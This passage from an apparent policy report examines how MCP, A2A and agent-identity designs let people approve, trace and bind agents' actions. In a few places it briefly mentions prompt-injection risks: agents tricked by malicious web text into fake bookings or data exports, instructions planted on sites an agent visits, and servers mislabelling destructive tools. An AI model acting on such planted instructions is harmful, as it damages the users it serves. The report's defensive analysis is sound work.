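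AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) listed 78,140 servers on 5 December. Only 24,806 of them named a package with download figures available from npm or PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code. Those packages had about 99 million downloads in 30 days, and ten listings accounted for 65 per cent of them. The total overstates the use of MCP, because two of the ten are general-purpose packages that people install for other reasons.

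If a few servers account for most real use, changing the protocol requires the cooperation of far fewer organisations than one would expect from the number of listings. That makes MCP easier to revise, and it would also help a rival get started if the rival could win over those few organisations.

A2A is an early example of a market tipping toward one standard. Dubach reports that its list of partners had roughly tripled, to more than 150, by July 2025. The following month, IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A, and IBM engineers joined A2A's steering committee. However, no public figures show A2A being used on the scale of MCP.

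Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, compared nine protocols and concluded that no universally accepted standard had yet emerged. This does not necessarily contradict Edwards's finding that the market has largely converged on MCP and A2A, because Edwards measured use rather than comparing designs, and a design can be well maintained without being popular. Sander and colleagues also doubt that any single protocol can be the most versatile, most efficient and easiest to adopt. They expect several protocols to work together in layers, in which case a protocol that dominated one layer would not necessarily dominate the others.

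### How often the protocols have changed

MCP has had five versions since November 2024, and three of the four revisions removed or replaced something that existing software could depend on. The March 2025 version replaced the original way of connecting to remote servers. It also added a way to send requests in batches, which the next version removed three months later. The July 2026 version went furthest, removing the opening exchange of messages and the continuing session that had linked an agent's software to a server. Developers had to rewrite programs that relied on sessions.

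A2A has changed in similar ways. Version 0.3, in July 2025, changed the standard web address for an Agent Card, so older software looked for the card in the wrong place. Version 1.0, in early 2026, changed the message format.

On this evidence, neither protocol is rigid yet, at least for its own maintainers. MCP's maintainers could publish a new version together with updated libraries in four programming languages, and large companies such as Cloudflare supported it from the first day. But an outsider who wanted companies to replace MCP would face all the coordination problems that kept networks on IPv4. As a standard spreads, influence over it may therefore move to the people who revise it rather than disappear.

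MCP's maintainers intend to make fewer breaking changes. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the protocol previously had no formal policy for removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning. New features can now start as optional extensions. When the maintainers announced the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate, they also promised to wait at least twelve months between marking a feature as outdated and removing it. This wait is good for companies that build on MCP, but it means a mistake in the core will take longer to remove.

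The July version may make later changes harder. Each request must now name its operation in a header, where firewalls and other equipment can read it without opening the message. Once companies have bought equipment that relies on those headers, the maintainers will find them hard to change. RFC 9170 suggests that the extension system could keep other parts of MCP flexible if developers use it often.

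### Which layers are still open

Tool access is the hardest layer for an outsider to replace, but its features that involve people are still changing. The July version redesigned how a server asks a user for confirmation mid-task, so that it works without a permanent connection. The database company Supabase said this would let its tools check with the user before deleting data, which it had found hard to do. A2A leads its rivals in communication between agents, but that layer is probably less entrenched than tool access because A2A has less demonstrated use.

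Standards for identity and delegation are the least settled. In Arthur's terms, adoption is still near its start, when a few large adopters could decide which standard prevails. Payment protocols for agents are also new, but they run on card networks, which are among the most entrenched systems in commerce. Other agent standards also build on older choices. The July version of MCP moved closer to the usual practice of OAuth, where one approval can cover many later actions. A designer who wanted a fresh approval for each important action would have to add it to OAuth, which is much older and more widely used than MCP.

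Acting early matters more for some hooks than for others. Chan and colleagues observe that a company can benefit from a system for supervising or undoing its own agents' actions even if few others adopt one, so companies can add such systems later. An identity for an agent is useful only if other parties recognise it. A signed record of delegation needs even wider adoption, because every agent that passes on the task has to add to it, much as every network on a route has to take part in BGPsec. If the common protocols spread without such a record, the first companies to add it will bear the cost while most of the chains they belong to remain incomplete.

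## Where the human stands when agents use tools and hand over tasks

MCP and A2A are the agent protocols closest to becoming entrenched, so any gaps in how they involve people may be hard to fix later. With either one, users can watch and stop much of what an agent does if their own software lets them. Neither protocol requires a person to approve ordinary actions.

### What MUST, SHOULD and MAY mean

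Technical standards use capitalised words to show how binding an instruction is. Scott Bradner defined these words for internet standards in RFC 2119 (1997). Software that ignores a MUST does not conform to the standard. Developers can depart from a SHOULD if they have a good reason and have weighed the consequences. MAY and OPTIONAL leave the choice to the developer.

Nobody enforces these words directly. A company that ignores a MUST will usually notice only if other software rejects its messages or a customer complains. So it matters a great deal whether the software at the other end can detect the violation.

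The overview of the November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Under the specification's own convention, only capitalised words carry the formal meaning, so this lower-case "must" expresses a principle, not a condition of conforming. The overview adds that MCP itself cannot enforce such principles. The detailed rules for tool calls use the capitalised word "SHOULD".

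### One tool call in MCP

Suppose the traveller's agent finds a cheap Friday afternoon flight but would need to move a meeting to book it. So far the traveller has allowed the agent only to read the calendar.

The traveller talks to an application called the host. A client inside the host sends the call to the calendar company's server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent and keeps the full conversation there, so the calendar company receives only what it needs.

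1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns a list that includes "move_event", with a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
2. The model reads the list and chooses "move_event". The host may show the traveller the proposed change and ask for approval.
3. The client sends the call with its access token. The token covers only reading, so the server refuses and names the missing permission. The client opens a browser, the traveller approves "change events", and the client receives a new token.
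4. The client sends the call again. Fourteen other people are due at the meeting, so the server replies with a question: should it go ahead and notify them all?
5. The traveller agrees, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.
6. The server moves the meeting and returns a result, which the host passes to the model.

The table shows where the traveller can step in, with the wording from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), *Authorization* (2026) and *Elicitation* (2026).

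| Point in the call | What the traveller may be able to do | What the rules oblige |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | See which tools the model can use | The application SHOULD show them |
| Before the call | See the inputs and refuse | The client SHOULD show the inputs and SHOULD ask about sensitive operations |
| Access token | Grant or refuse a permission | Authorization is OPTIONAL |
| The server's question | Answer, decline or cancel | The server MAY ask; a client that supports questions MUST offer ways to decline and cancel |
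| During and after the call | Notice that a tool is running; check a log | The application SHOULD indicate tool use, and the client SHOULD log it |

The prompt before a tool call is the traveller's best chance to stop a mistake. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules on tools, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse the call, but developers may design the interaction however they like. The same sentence appeared in the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the maintainers kept it in July 2026 when they rewrote much of the rest.

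The calendar company cannot tell whether the host asked for the traveller's approval. The call includes the tool's name, its inputs, the protocol version and some details about the client, but it has no field for approval. Changing SHOULD to MUST would therefore mean that careless developers were breaking the rules, but it would not help the services receiving their calls to detect it.

Hosts also need a way to decide which calls need a prompt. A server can attach annotations to a tool, for example to mark it as read-only, and a host could skip the prompt for such tools. But a malicious server could put the same label on a tool that deletes data. Clients therefore MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so someone on the host's side has to decide which servers to trust.

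The server can check the access token itself. A server that uses MCP's authorization scheme MUST reject any token that was not meant for it, however the host behaves. But the permission is broad. Once the traveller has approved "change events", the agent can change any event until the token expires, and the client may then be able to get a new one without asking the traveller. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that agents' tasks can run for much longer than was assumed in traditional uses of OAuth, so the July version documents how clients can request refresh tokens, which renew access.

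Some users never see an approval screen. In Anthropic's Claude, a company's administrator can authorise a connection once, and employees inherit the access when they first log in. This seems reasonable when the employer owns a connected calendar and the agent really acts for the employer, but it means the organisation makes the decision instead of the user.

The July version gives organisations another means of control. It requires headers that let a company set its own network equipment to block calls to "delete_event", whatever the host does. Before July, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, organisations had no clean way to allow or refuse a particular call by one agent for one user.

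### Questions from the server

The question about the fourteen guests is an example of elicitation, MCP's term for a server's request for user input. A server can ask in two ways. In form mode, the client shows the traveller a short form and sends the answers to the server. In URL mode, the client sends the traveller to a web page, and whatever the traveller types there does not pass through the client or the model. Servers MUST use URL mode for passwords and payment details.

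MCP's firmest rules about people apply to elicitation, in which a server requests information from the user through the client. A client that supports elicitation MUST make clear which server is requesting the information and MUST let the user review and change a form before sending it. The client MUST NOT open a web page without the user's explicit consent. The server MUST handle a refusal.

Elicitation is optional, however, for both servers and clients. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) forbids servers to send questions to clients that have not declared support for it. But Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists an error code for clients that lack a required capability, so the calendar company could refuse to move meetings for any client that cannot put questions to its user.

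In form mode, the server's only evidence of approval is that some software sent back the word "accept". Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes how the official Ruby library passes each question to a function the developer wrote, then repeats the call automatically. That function would normally show the traveller a form, but a developer who wanted fewer interruptions could have it accept everything.

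URL mode gives the server better evidence because the traveller acts on a page the server's operator can control. The server MUST also verify that the person who opens the page is the one whose agent made the request. Otherwise, an attacker could start a request and trick somebody else into approving it. Even this might fail if the agent can operate the traveller's own browser.

MCP launched without elicitation. The maintainers added it in the June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). That revision only recommended that applications offer ways to decline and cancel (SHOULD), according to Glama's copy of the text. The November revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) made this a requirement (MUST) and introduced URL mode, which a Model Context Protocol proposal had recommended for credentials and payments.

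The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, has since copied the feature. Its version was finalised on 24 July 2026 (Agent Client Protocol, 2026), and its rules repeat MCP's requirements almost exactly.

A way to consult people was absent at first, but within about a year two protocols had one. This is fairly good evidence that designers can still add accountability features after launch, but much weaker evidence that people are being consulted, since an application can conform to MCP without ever using elicitation.

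### One task in A2A

Suppose the traveller's agent asks the hotel chain's agent to book three nights. The traveller's agent first reads the hotel's Agent Card, which is kept at a fixed place on the hotel's website, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The card lists the hotel agent's skills and how callers must authenticate, according to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*.

The task the traveller's agent sends normally goes from "submitted" to "working". It ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", the four final states in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

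The hotel's agent can also pause. If two rooms fit the budget, it can set the state to "input-required" and ask which one to book. If it needs further credentials, for example to use the traveller's loyalty account, it can set the state to "auth-required". The May 2025 version of A2A recommended this with a "SHOULD" but did not require it.

These pauses do not necessarily involve a person. A guide to the protocol by the college VIPS explains that the agent sends its question to the caller and waits. The caller here is the traveller's agent, which could ask the traveller or choose a room itself. Either way, the hotel's agent would receive an answer and could proceed.

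The traveller can cancel the booking before the task ends, but only if their software has a cancel button and passes the request on. The A2A principle of "opaque execution" also allows the hotel's agent to keep its workings private. So if it hands the airport transfer to a taxi firm's agent, the traveller may learn only that a taxi is coming.

A2A has one feature that could make human approval binding. An Agent Card can list extensions to the basic protocol and mark some as required. The official A2A library for the Go programming language defines an error for callers that have not declared support for a required extension. A hotel could therefore require an extension that carries the guest's signed approval, much as AP2's mandates do for payments. The hotel can check a signature, unlike the prompt in an MCP host.

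### A gap analysis of five protocols

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examined five protocols as they stood in June 2026: MCP, A2A, ACP, ANP and ERC-8004. ACP is IBM's protocol for structured messages between agents, and IBM had already merged it into A2A. ANP routes messages between agents without a central registry. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

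They assessed whether each protocol defines six things:

- Membership: how agents join a group, leave it and receive roles.
- Deliberation: how agents make and challenge arguments in turn.
- Voting: how a group combines its members' preferences into a decision.
- Dissent preservation: how minority views stay in the record.
- Human escalation: when and how a decision goes to a person.
- Audit: a tamper-evident log from which someone can reconstruct the decision.

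A protocol scored 2 for each item its specification fully supported, 1 for each it partially supported and 0 for each it lacked, for a maximum of 12.

| Protocol | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Dissent | Human escalation | Audit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | 1 |
| A2A | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 1 |
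| ACP | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 2 |
| ANP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | 2 |

No protocol fully supported anything, and together the five earned 6 of a possible 60 points. Human escalation was absent from all of them.

These low scores come from Kang and Diponegoro's study of how groups of agents make collective decisions. In their main example, five agents vote on whether a system's design meets compliance rules, and the question goes to a vice-president if their average confidence falls below 0.6. The six items were drawn partly from parliamentary procedure and the philosophy of Jürgen Habermas. An agent that moves a meeting for one traveller doesn't need voting or a record of dissent, so most of the missing points have little bearing on whether that traveller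 is in control.

The analysis also counts only what a specification contains, as Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge. This is a sensible way to find out what every user of a protocol can rely on, but it cannot measure how much control people have in practice. A host could require approval before every call, and MCP's score would stay the same.

Kang and Diponegoro's decision to give MCP no credit for elicitation is harder to defend. They reasoned that asking a user for input is different from escalating a group's decision to someone in authority. But their rule gives partial credit to a feature that meets part of a definition, and elicitation lets a server put a decision to a person, though MCP doesn't specify when a server must do so. They gave MCP its point for audit because it kept sessions and returned structured responses, although it had no tamper-evident log. By that standard, elicitation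 probably deserves a point as well, which would raise MCP's score to 2 and leave human escalation absent from four protocols instead of five.

The MCP row is also out of date because the July version removed sessions. That version added conventions for tracing a request across several systems, which could help an auditor, but they don't provide a tamper-evident log either.

None of the five specifications defines when a decision has to go to a person. This matches the MCP and A2A examples above, in which the host's developer, the server's operator or the calling agent decides whether to ask.

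### Should approval be left to applications?

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had good reasons to leave approval to the host. One design principle in the protocol's architecture document is that servers should be extremely easy to build, so hosts do the complicated work and the core protocol stays small. A calendar company, for example, is more likely to offer a server if it has little to build.

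A single rule would also work badly for some uses. An agent planning a trip might make 200 calls, most of them to read fares and available dates. If each approval took ten seconds, the traveller would spend more than half an hour clicking, and would probably stop reading the prompts. A hospital might want a person to approve every change to a patient's record, while a shop that checks its stock overnight has nobody on hand to ask. Applications can adapt to these differences quickly, whereas MCP's latest revision came eight months after the previous one.

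The argument for a rule in the protocol is mainly about competition. Suppose one company's travel agent asks the customer before each booking, while a rival's agent books immediately and is advertised as faster. Both can conform to MCP, because it recommends prompts (a SHOULD) but doesn't require them. If customers prefer the faster product, the careful company will face pressure to drop its prompts. If airlines and hotels rejected bookings without proof of the customer's approval, neither company could gain by dropping the prompts.

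Leaving work to applications also creates problems. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, surveyed 18 protocols and found that few offer much help with clarifying or verifying what a message means. An agent told to "Book a flight to Springfield" may need to ask which Springfield, and developers often have to build that step themselves, in ways that make systems harder to maintain and connect. The survey focuses more on misunderstanding than on authority, but asking the user to confirm can help with both. The July version of MCP may have added to developers' work, since SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that it shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

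The case for a common minimum requirement seems strongest for actions that have serious consequences and are hard to undo, such as deleting data, because they are rare enough that asking a person first would take little time. The server's operator often knows best which actions these are. A modest rule would be that any client acting for a person MUST support elicitation. Servers could then ask when it mattered, without slowing ordinary calls. Developers could no longer avoid the question by leaving the feature out, though servers still could not be sure that a person had answered.

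### What extensions could add, and what would need a redesign

MCP's maintainers could adopt that rule by changing the specification's text, without adding new messages. They could make the host's prompts a MUST in the same way. Most existing software would still work, though some would no longer conform.

MCP extensions can preserve consent. MCP Apps, for example, lets a server show interactive pages inside the host, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that clicking a button there goes through the same consent path as a direct tool call. An extension could also attach a signed approval to each call. But an MCP connection can still work when only one side supports an extension, so a calendar company that wanted a signature every time would have to turn away clients that could not supply one. A2A's "required" setting makes such a rule easier to announce, but a hotel that used it would still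 lose bookings from agents without the extension.

Kang and Diponegoro thought A2A extensions could in principle supply all six things they looked for, because an extension can add new data, requirements and task states. By June 2026 they had found no proposal to do so, but they expected the gap to narrow within six to twelve months.

Making approval a condition of every consequential action would require a redesign. Each server would have to reject calls without proof of approval, each client would need a way to produce that proof, and servers would need a reliable way to tell which key belonged to the traveller. Clients that could not produce proof would stop working for those actions. Adding group decisions to MCP would also be awkward, according to Kang and Diponegoro, because each agent would have to act as client and server at once. They thought sessions would have helped a little,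 but MCP no longer has them.

The hardest thing to add to A2A would be a view of what happens after the first handover. The hotel's agent would have to disclose that it had passed work to the taxi firm's agent, which would have to disclose any further handovers of its own. That would go against the principle of opaque execution.

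## Tying an agent to a responsible person or company

Even if A2A made the hotel's agent disclose every handover, the traveller might learn only that some other software had taken over the airport transfer. To get a refund or go to court, the traveller needs a person or company that is responsible for that software. Identity binding provides one by linking an agent or its actions to a legal identity. Engineers have proposed many ways to do this, which are hard to compare because "agent identity" can mean several things.

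### Four meanings of "agent identity"

An airline that asks which agent is booking a seat could want any of these answers:

- The software: a particular company's travel assistant, in a particular version.
- The running instance: the one copy working on this trip, with its own memory, tools and history.
- The operator: the company that runs the software.
- The principal: the traveller.

Identifying an agent's instance and identifying its principal serve different purposes. If one instance has read a malicious web page and started making fake bookings, the airline would want to block that instance without blocking every customer who uses the same product. If the traveller disputes a charge, the airline needs to identify the principal. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), an account of recent meetings at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF),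 notes that engineers have often been imprecise about whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one instance of it.

Instances are also hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often a group of instances running on several models. An identifier for an instance may therefore refer to something that existed for only a few seconds.

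### Binding, certificates and IDs

Chan and colleagues describe three functions for infrastructure around agents. Attribution connects actions and other information to particular agents, users or companies. Interaction covers how agents deal with others, for example through separate channels for agents that a service could shut down during an incident without cutting off its human customers. Response means detecting and repairing harm, for example by reporting incidents or undoing an agent's actions. Attribution, the function that concerns identity, has three parts.

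Identity binding means checking who someone is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to car registration, which connects a car to its driver through a number plate and a registry. More than one party can be responsible, such as an employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both. Some binding already happens by default. A bank has to verify its customers, so when an agent logs in to a customer's account, the bank can attribute the agent's actions to that customer. But there is no comparable system for agents that deal with each other.

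Certification provides assurance about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has or whether it deletes sensitive data. The value of that assurance depends on how reliable the certifier is. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Untrustworthy sites may have had more reason to seek a seal.

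An agent ID is a unique identifier for an agent instance that can have certificates and bound identities attached. It could connect sub-agents to the agent that created them, which would help if someone had split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. An OAuth token cannot do this because it works with only one service. But if records of an ID's use leaked, attackers could learn which websites a valuable target's agent visits and plant malicious instructions there.

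### A delegation that the user signs

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into a more specific scheme, designed to let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the user has granted the necessary permissions. The scheme extends OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth that lets people use one account to sign in to many websites.

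1. The traveller logs in to an OpenID provider, which issues an ordinary ID token about the traveller.
2. The traveller registers the agent with the provider. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
3. The traveller signs a delegation token that refers to both of the other tokens. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the traveller has cancelled it.
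4. The airline checks all three tokens before it lets the agent book.

The user's signature is meant to prevent forgery and to show that the user knowingly granted the permissions. This would depend on who controls the signing key. If the agent's vendor held the key, the vendor could sign without asking the user.

Users would also have to set precise limits on their agents. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce by itself, so they suggest that a model translate it into formal rules for the user to check. For example, a user might allow access to everything about "projectAlpha" except the financial folders, and the model would list which folders the agent may open and which to block. A service can enforce such a list without judging what the agent is trying to do. South and colleagues leave open how reliably models can make these translations.

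### One booking over three hops

Suppose the traveller authorises an assistant, which calls a travel agency's agent, which calls an airline's agent. OAuth has had a way to handle such chains since January 2020, when the IETF published RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues.

Under this standard, software can swap one access token for another that suits its next call. It sends the authorization server a token that represents the user, and can add one that represents itself. The new token can then name both the user, in its "sub" (subject) field, and the software acting for the user, in its "act" (actor) field. Any earlier actors are nested inside the "act" field, one within another.

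Assume for now that every company trusts the same authorization server. The tokens could then look like this:

| Hop | "sub" | "act" | Where the token works | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller authorises assistant | Traveller | None yet | The authorization server | Flight and hotel, up to £700 |
| Assistant calls travel agency's agent | Traveller | Assistant | Travel agency | Flights, up to £400 |
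| Travel agency's agent calls airline's agent | Traveller | Travel agency's agent, with the assistant inside | Airline | One named flight, up to £310 |

The airline can see whose trip it is and which two agents passed on the request. RFC 8693 allows this but does not require it. The token that represents the acting software is optional, and the server decides whether the new token names both parties.

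If the server leaves out "act", the token names only the traveller, and the airline cannot tell from it that software made the request. The standard's term for this is impersonation. In *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, Darinor (2026) gives the example of an agent tricked by malicious text into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m. The company's log would show a legitimate export by a legitimate employee.

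The traveller's authorisation can also go unrecorded. The travel agency's agent might use the agency's own account with the airline, so that "sub" identifies the agency and the traveller appears only as a passenger in the booking. The airline would still have a responsible company to contact, but it would not see the traveller's £400 limit and could not check that the traveller had authorised anything.

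A full chain of actors also gives less assurance than it appears to. According to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain over several token exchanges. Prasad and colleagues wrote in the first version of their proposal that the token includes earlier actors for information only.

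Cancelling permission is difficult for a similar reason. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that does not tightly link the old token to the new one. If the traveller cancels the assistant's permission at noon, the airline's token may therefore keep working until it expires. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the token in the standard's example lasts one minute.

### Authority that can only narrow

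Each agent in the table receives less authority than the one before it, but RFC 8693 does not guarantee this. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) explains that in many systems only the issuing server's policy enforces this reduction, and a distant airline cannot check it. The assumption of a shared server also fails when agents from many companies meet without a prior agreement. Reece's document is one person's list of requirements, not an IETF standard, but it describes the problem in unusual detail.

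A chain of signatures could solve part of it. The traveller signs a statement that the assistant's key may spend £700 on travel. The assistant signs a statement that the travel agency's key may spend £400 on flights, and so on. The airline then checks every signature and confirms that each limit falls within the one before it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this way of using cryptography to narrow permissions but notes that the choice of limits may still depend on a model.

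Even if no agent can pass on more authority than it has, total spending can exceed the original limit. If the assistant passes its full £700 limit to both the travel agency's agent and the hotel's agent, together they could spend £1,400. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total of what both agents spend. The survey describes one system, Bounded Agents, that does something like this by tracking a session's history and budget.

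The airline also has to check whether the principal has a right to the booking the agent wants to change. An agent with permission to change bookings could otherwise be tricked into changing a stranger's. Reece wants services to check both the agent's authority and the principal's rights, and to be able to verify that no agent along the way has altered the principal's identity.

One of Reece's requirements would be a strong accountability hook. A principal or company could mark certain actions as needing a fresh human decision, and agents further down the chain could add marks but never remove them. A service that did not recognise a mark would have to refuse the action. Ignoring the hook would therefore stop the transaction, which makes it more like TLS 1.3 than the optional privacy extension for IPv6. But the hook fails if the agent can act with the traveller's own password, because no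 token can then show that someone other than the agent approved the action.

### How the designs compare

The OAuth working group has been examining whether its long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement, as Flanagan (2026) reported in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. Several people have proposed extensions in individual drafts, which the working group may never adopt. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to show who acts for whom and what type of actor each one is. Kumar (2026) would require authenticated human consent. Prasad and colleagues would give each chain of actors a permanent identifier and could also have every actor sign its own step.

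Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, wrote one of the two proposals named AAuth. In *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), he observes that under OAuth, an identifier a client gets from Google is meaningless at GitHub. AAuth gives each agent instance its own identifier and a key with which it signs every request, so a thief who steals a token cannot use it without the key. The user can have a "person server" that records consent and represents the user.

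A service can use AAuth in four ways. It can decide whether to grant access based on the agent's identity alone, or ask the user directly through a browser. It can accept a person server's statement about who the user is and what they agreed to. Or it can run its own access server, which deals with the person server. Each party can start using AAuth without waiting for the others, which should help it avoid the low adoption that BGPsec has had. The drawback is that the simplest version involves no person. Even with a person server, Hardt allows either a human or an AI to make the decisions.

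The other *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) is for customer-service agents that people reach by telephone or text message, where the usual OAuth approval page isn't available. Rosenberg and White were concerned that such agents often have privileged accounts covering every customer, so a model that confused two patients could send a prescription to the wrong one. In their design, the agent asks for personal details and sends them to an authorization server, which issues a token only if the details match one customer.

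This works if most combinations of details belong to nobody. For example, the last four digits of a US Social Security number and a date of birth within the past century give about 10,000 × 36,500, or 365 million, combinations. With a million customers, a random error would match someone at most about once in 365 tries, and adding a full name would make a match much rarer. But a fraudster with leaked data can enter a real customer's details. The design also lets a human employee approve more powerful tokens. Rosenberg and White's draft expired in April 2026.

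The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) group works on identities that let running software prove what it is without storing a password that someone might copy. Hardt, who has a rival design, says WIMSE operates within a single company's trust domain, but Reece notes that the group's remit covers several systems and domains. They agree that WIMSE does not yet solve the case of agents that delegate to each other across companies. The group is now also working on an AI Identity Management System, according to Flanagan.

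Web Bot Auth has the narrower purpose of helping websites tell a known company's agent from an impostor. An operator publishes a public key on its website and signs its agents' requests with the matching secret key, so that other sites can recognise them.

KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, uses decentralised identifiers, whose keys others can look up without relying on one central login provider. Delegations are verifiable credentials with an explicit scope. The identity-verification company Vouched donated the design to a standards group in March 2026, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). In early demonstrations, agents completed purchases while identifying themselves, the buyer and what the buyer had permitted. These reports come from the organisations promoting KYA-OS, and demonstrations are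 weak evidence of adoption. The lowest of KYA-OS's three levels also accepts existing login identifiers, and signed delegation begins only at the second.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The user and the software acting for them, if the server includes both | Whether the earlier steps are accurate and the authority only narrowed |
| Hardt's AAuth | Which instance signed a request and, with a person server, the user's identity and consent | Who is behind the agent in the simplest version |
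| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | That the caller's details match one customer | Whether the caller is that customer |
| WIMSE | Which running software is making a request | Whom it acts for across a chain of companies |
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator's agent is making a request | The user and the user's permission |
| KYA-OS, from its second level | The agent and a signed, limited delegation | Whether the issuer of a credential checked the person properly |

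Some of these designs could work together. A website might use Web Bot Auth to recognise the operator and OAuth to check the user's permission. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), Flanagan takes a broader view and finds less direct duplication than one might expect. The greater danger for human control is probably that companies will adopt the parts that identify software and leave out the parts that identify a principal, because the software parts are easier to deploy and already solve the problem of unwanted traffic.

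### The US standards agency's project

In February 2026, NIST asked for advice on this problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. Their questions included how to handle authority that an agent exercises for someone else, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's so that a person can approve its actions. They were considering OAuth, OpenID Connect, MCP and several standards for managing software identities.

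The project would initially cover agents inside companies, where an employer can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues left out external agents from untrusted sources but might address public-facing and individual agents later. This is a sensible place to begin, but it excludes much of the Lisbon example, in which a private traveller's agent deals with companies that know nothing about it.

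The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Kotz describes one of these responses, from two cybersecurity coalitions that wanted identity binding and the terms of a delegation to be auditable.

On 27 August, NIST published *Back to the Future*, in which two of its staff set out some of what it had learned. They wrote that people commonly share their passwords with agents, which makes it unclear who did what. They concluded that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. They thought existing standards could handle many uses inside companies. Consumer agents were harder, because a shop may struggle to tell an agent from a customer, and the FIDO Alliance's work on credentials for agents was still at an early stage. They expected people to keep sharing passwords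 unless the secure method was also the easy one.

Galluzzo still called the demonstration project "planned" in the description of a conference session on 10 November. NIST intends to publish a practical guide but has not settled on a design for companies to use. Its main effect so far has probably been to strengthen the view that an agent should act under its own identity instead of using its user's.

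### Accountability and privacy

An identifier that makes an agent accountable can also link a person's separate activities. Flanagan imagines using agents to look for housing, manage a medical condition and find a new contract without telling current clients. If the agents' identifiers all led back to the same person, the services they used could combine their information about that person. They might learn more than they would from web browsing, because an agent's instructions can reveal what someone wants, why they want it and what they can afford. Chan and colleagues add that reduced anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers, and they do not think every agent should have a bound identity.

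One reply is that a service often needs proof of authority but not a name. Verifiable credentials can provide this through selective disclosure. In one common method, the issuer combines each personal detail with a random number, computes a short code from the result and signs the list of codes. To prove that its user is an adult, an agent shows the signed list, the age detail and the random number for that detail. The service recomputes the code and finds it on the list, but can't read the other details.

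Selective disclosure does not by itself prevent tracking. If the agent showed the same signed list to a housing website and a pharmacy, they could recognise it and combine their records. Preventing this requires a fresh credential for each use, or more advanced cryptography that proves a valid signature exists without showing it. South and colleagues note that verifiable credentials still lack some of the well-tested tools that OpenID Connect has for renewing and cancelling permissions. They expect combining verifiable credentials with OpenID Connect will often be most practical.

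A trusted intermediary could instead hold the user's identity and reveal it only when necessary. Chan and colleagues compare this to an internet provider sharing a customer's details during a criminal investigation. The housing website and the pharmacy could each receive a different identifier, which only the intermediary could connect. This protects users from the services, but it makes the intermediary powerful and an attractive target for hackers. The arrangement also requires rules on who may ask for a name, and when. If services had to contact the intermediary before each action, it would see everything the agent did. Reece prefers checks that don't require this contact, but services then take longer to learn that a permission has been cancelled.

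Chains of agents raise the same problem. Prasad and colleagues offer three settings, in which the next service sees the whole chain, a selected part of it, or only the current actor. The last setting protects privacy best, but an airline that sees only the travel agency's agent cannot refuse requests that came through an assistant the airline distrusts.

The privacy objection is strongest against a permanent identifier that every service can read, and much weaker against the general idea of tying agents to a responsible person or company. Accountability requires that someone can find the responsible person after serious harm, but a hotel or shop rarely needs to do this itself. Designs that protect privacy are more complicated, however, and some companies would profit from the tracking that simpler designs allow. The history of IPv6 suggests settling the choice of design before deployment.

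### Agents without a clear human principal

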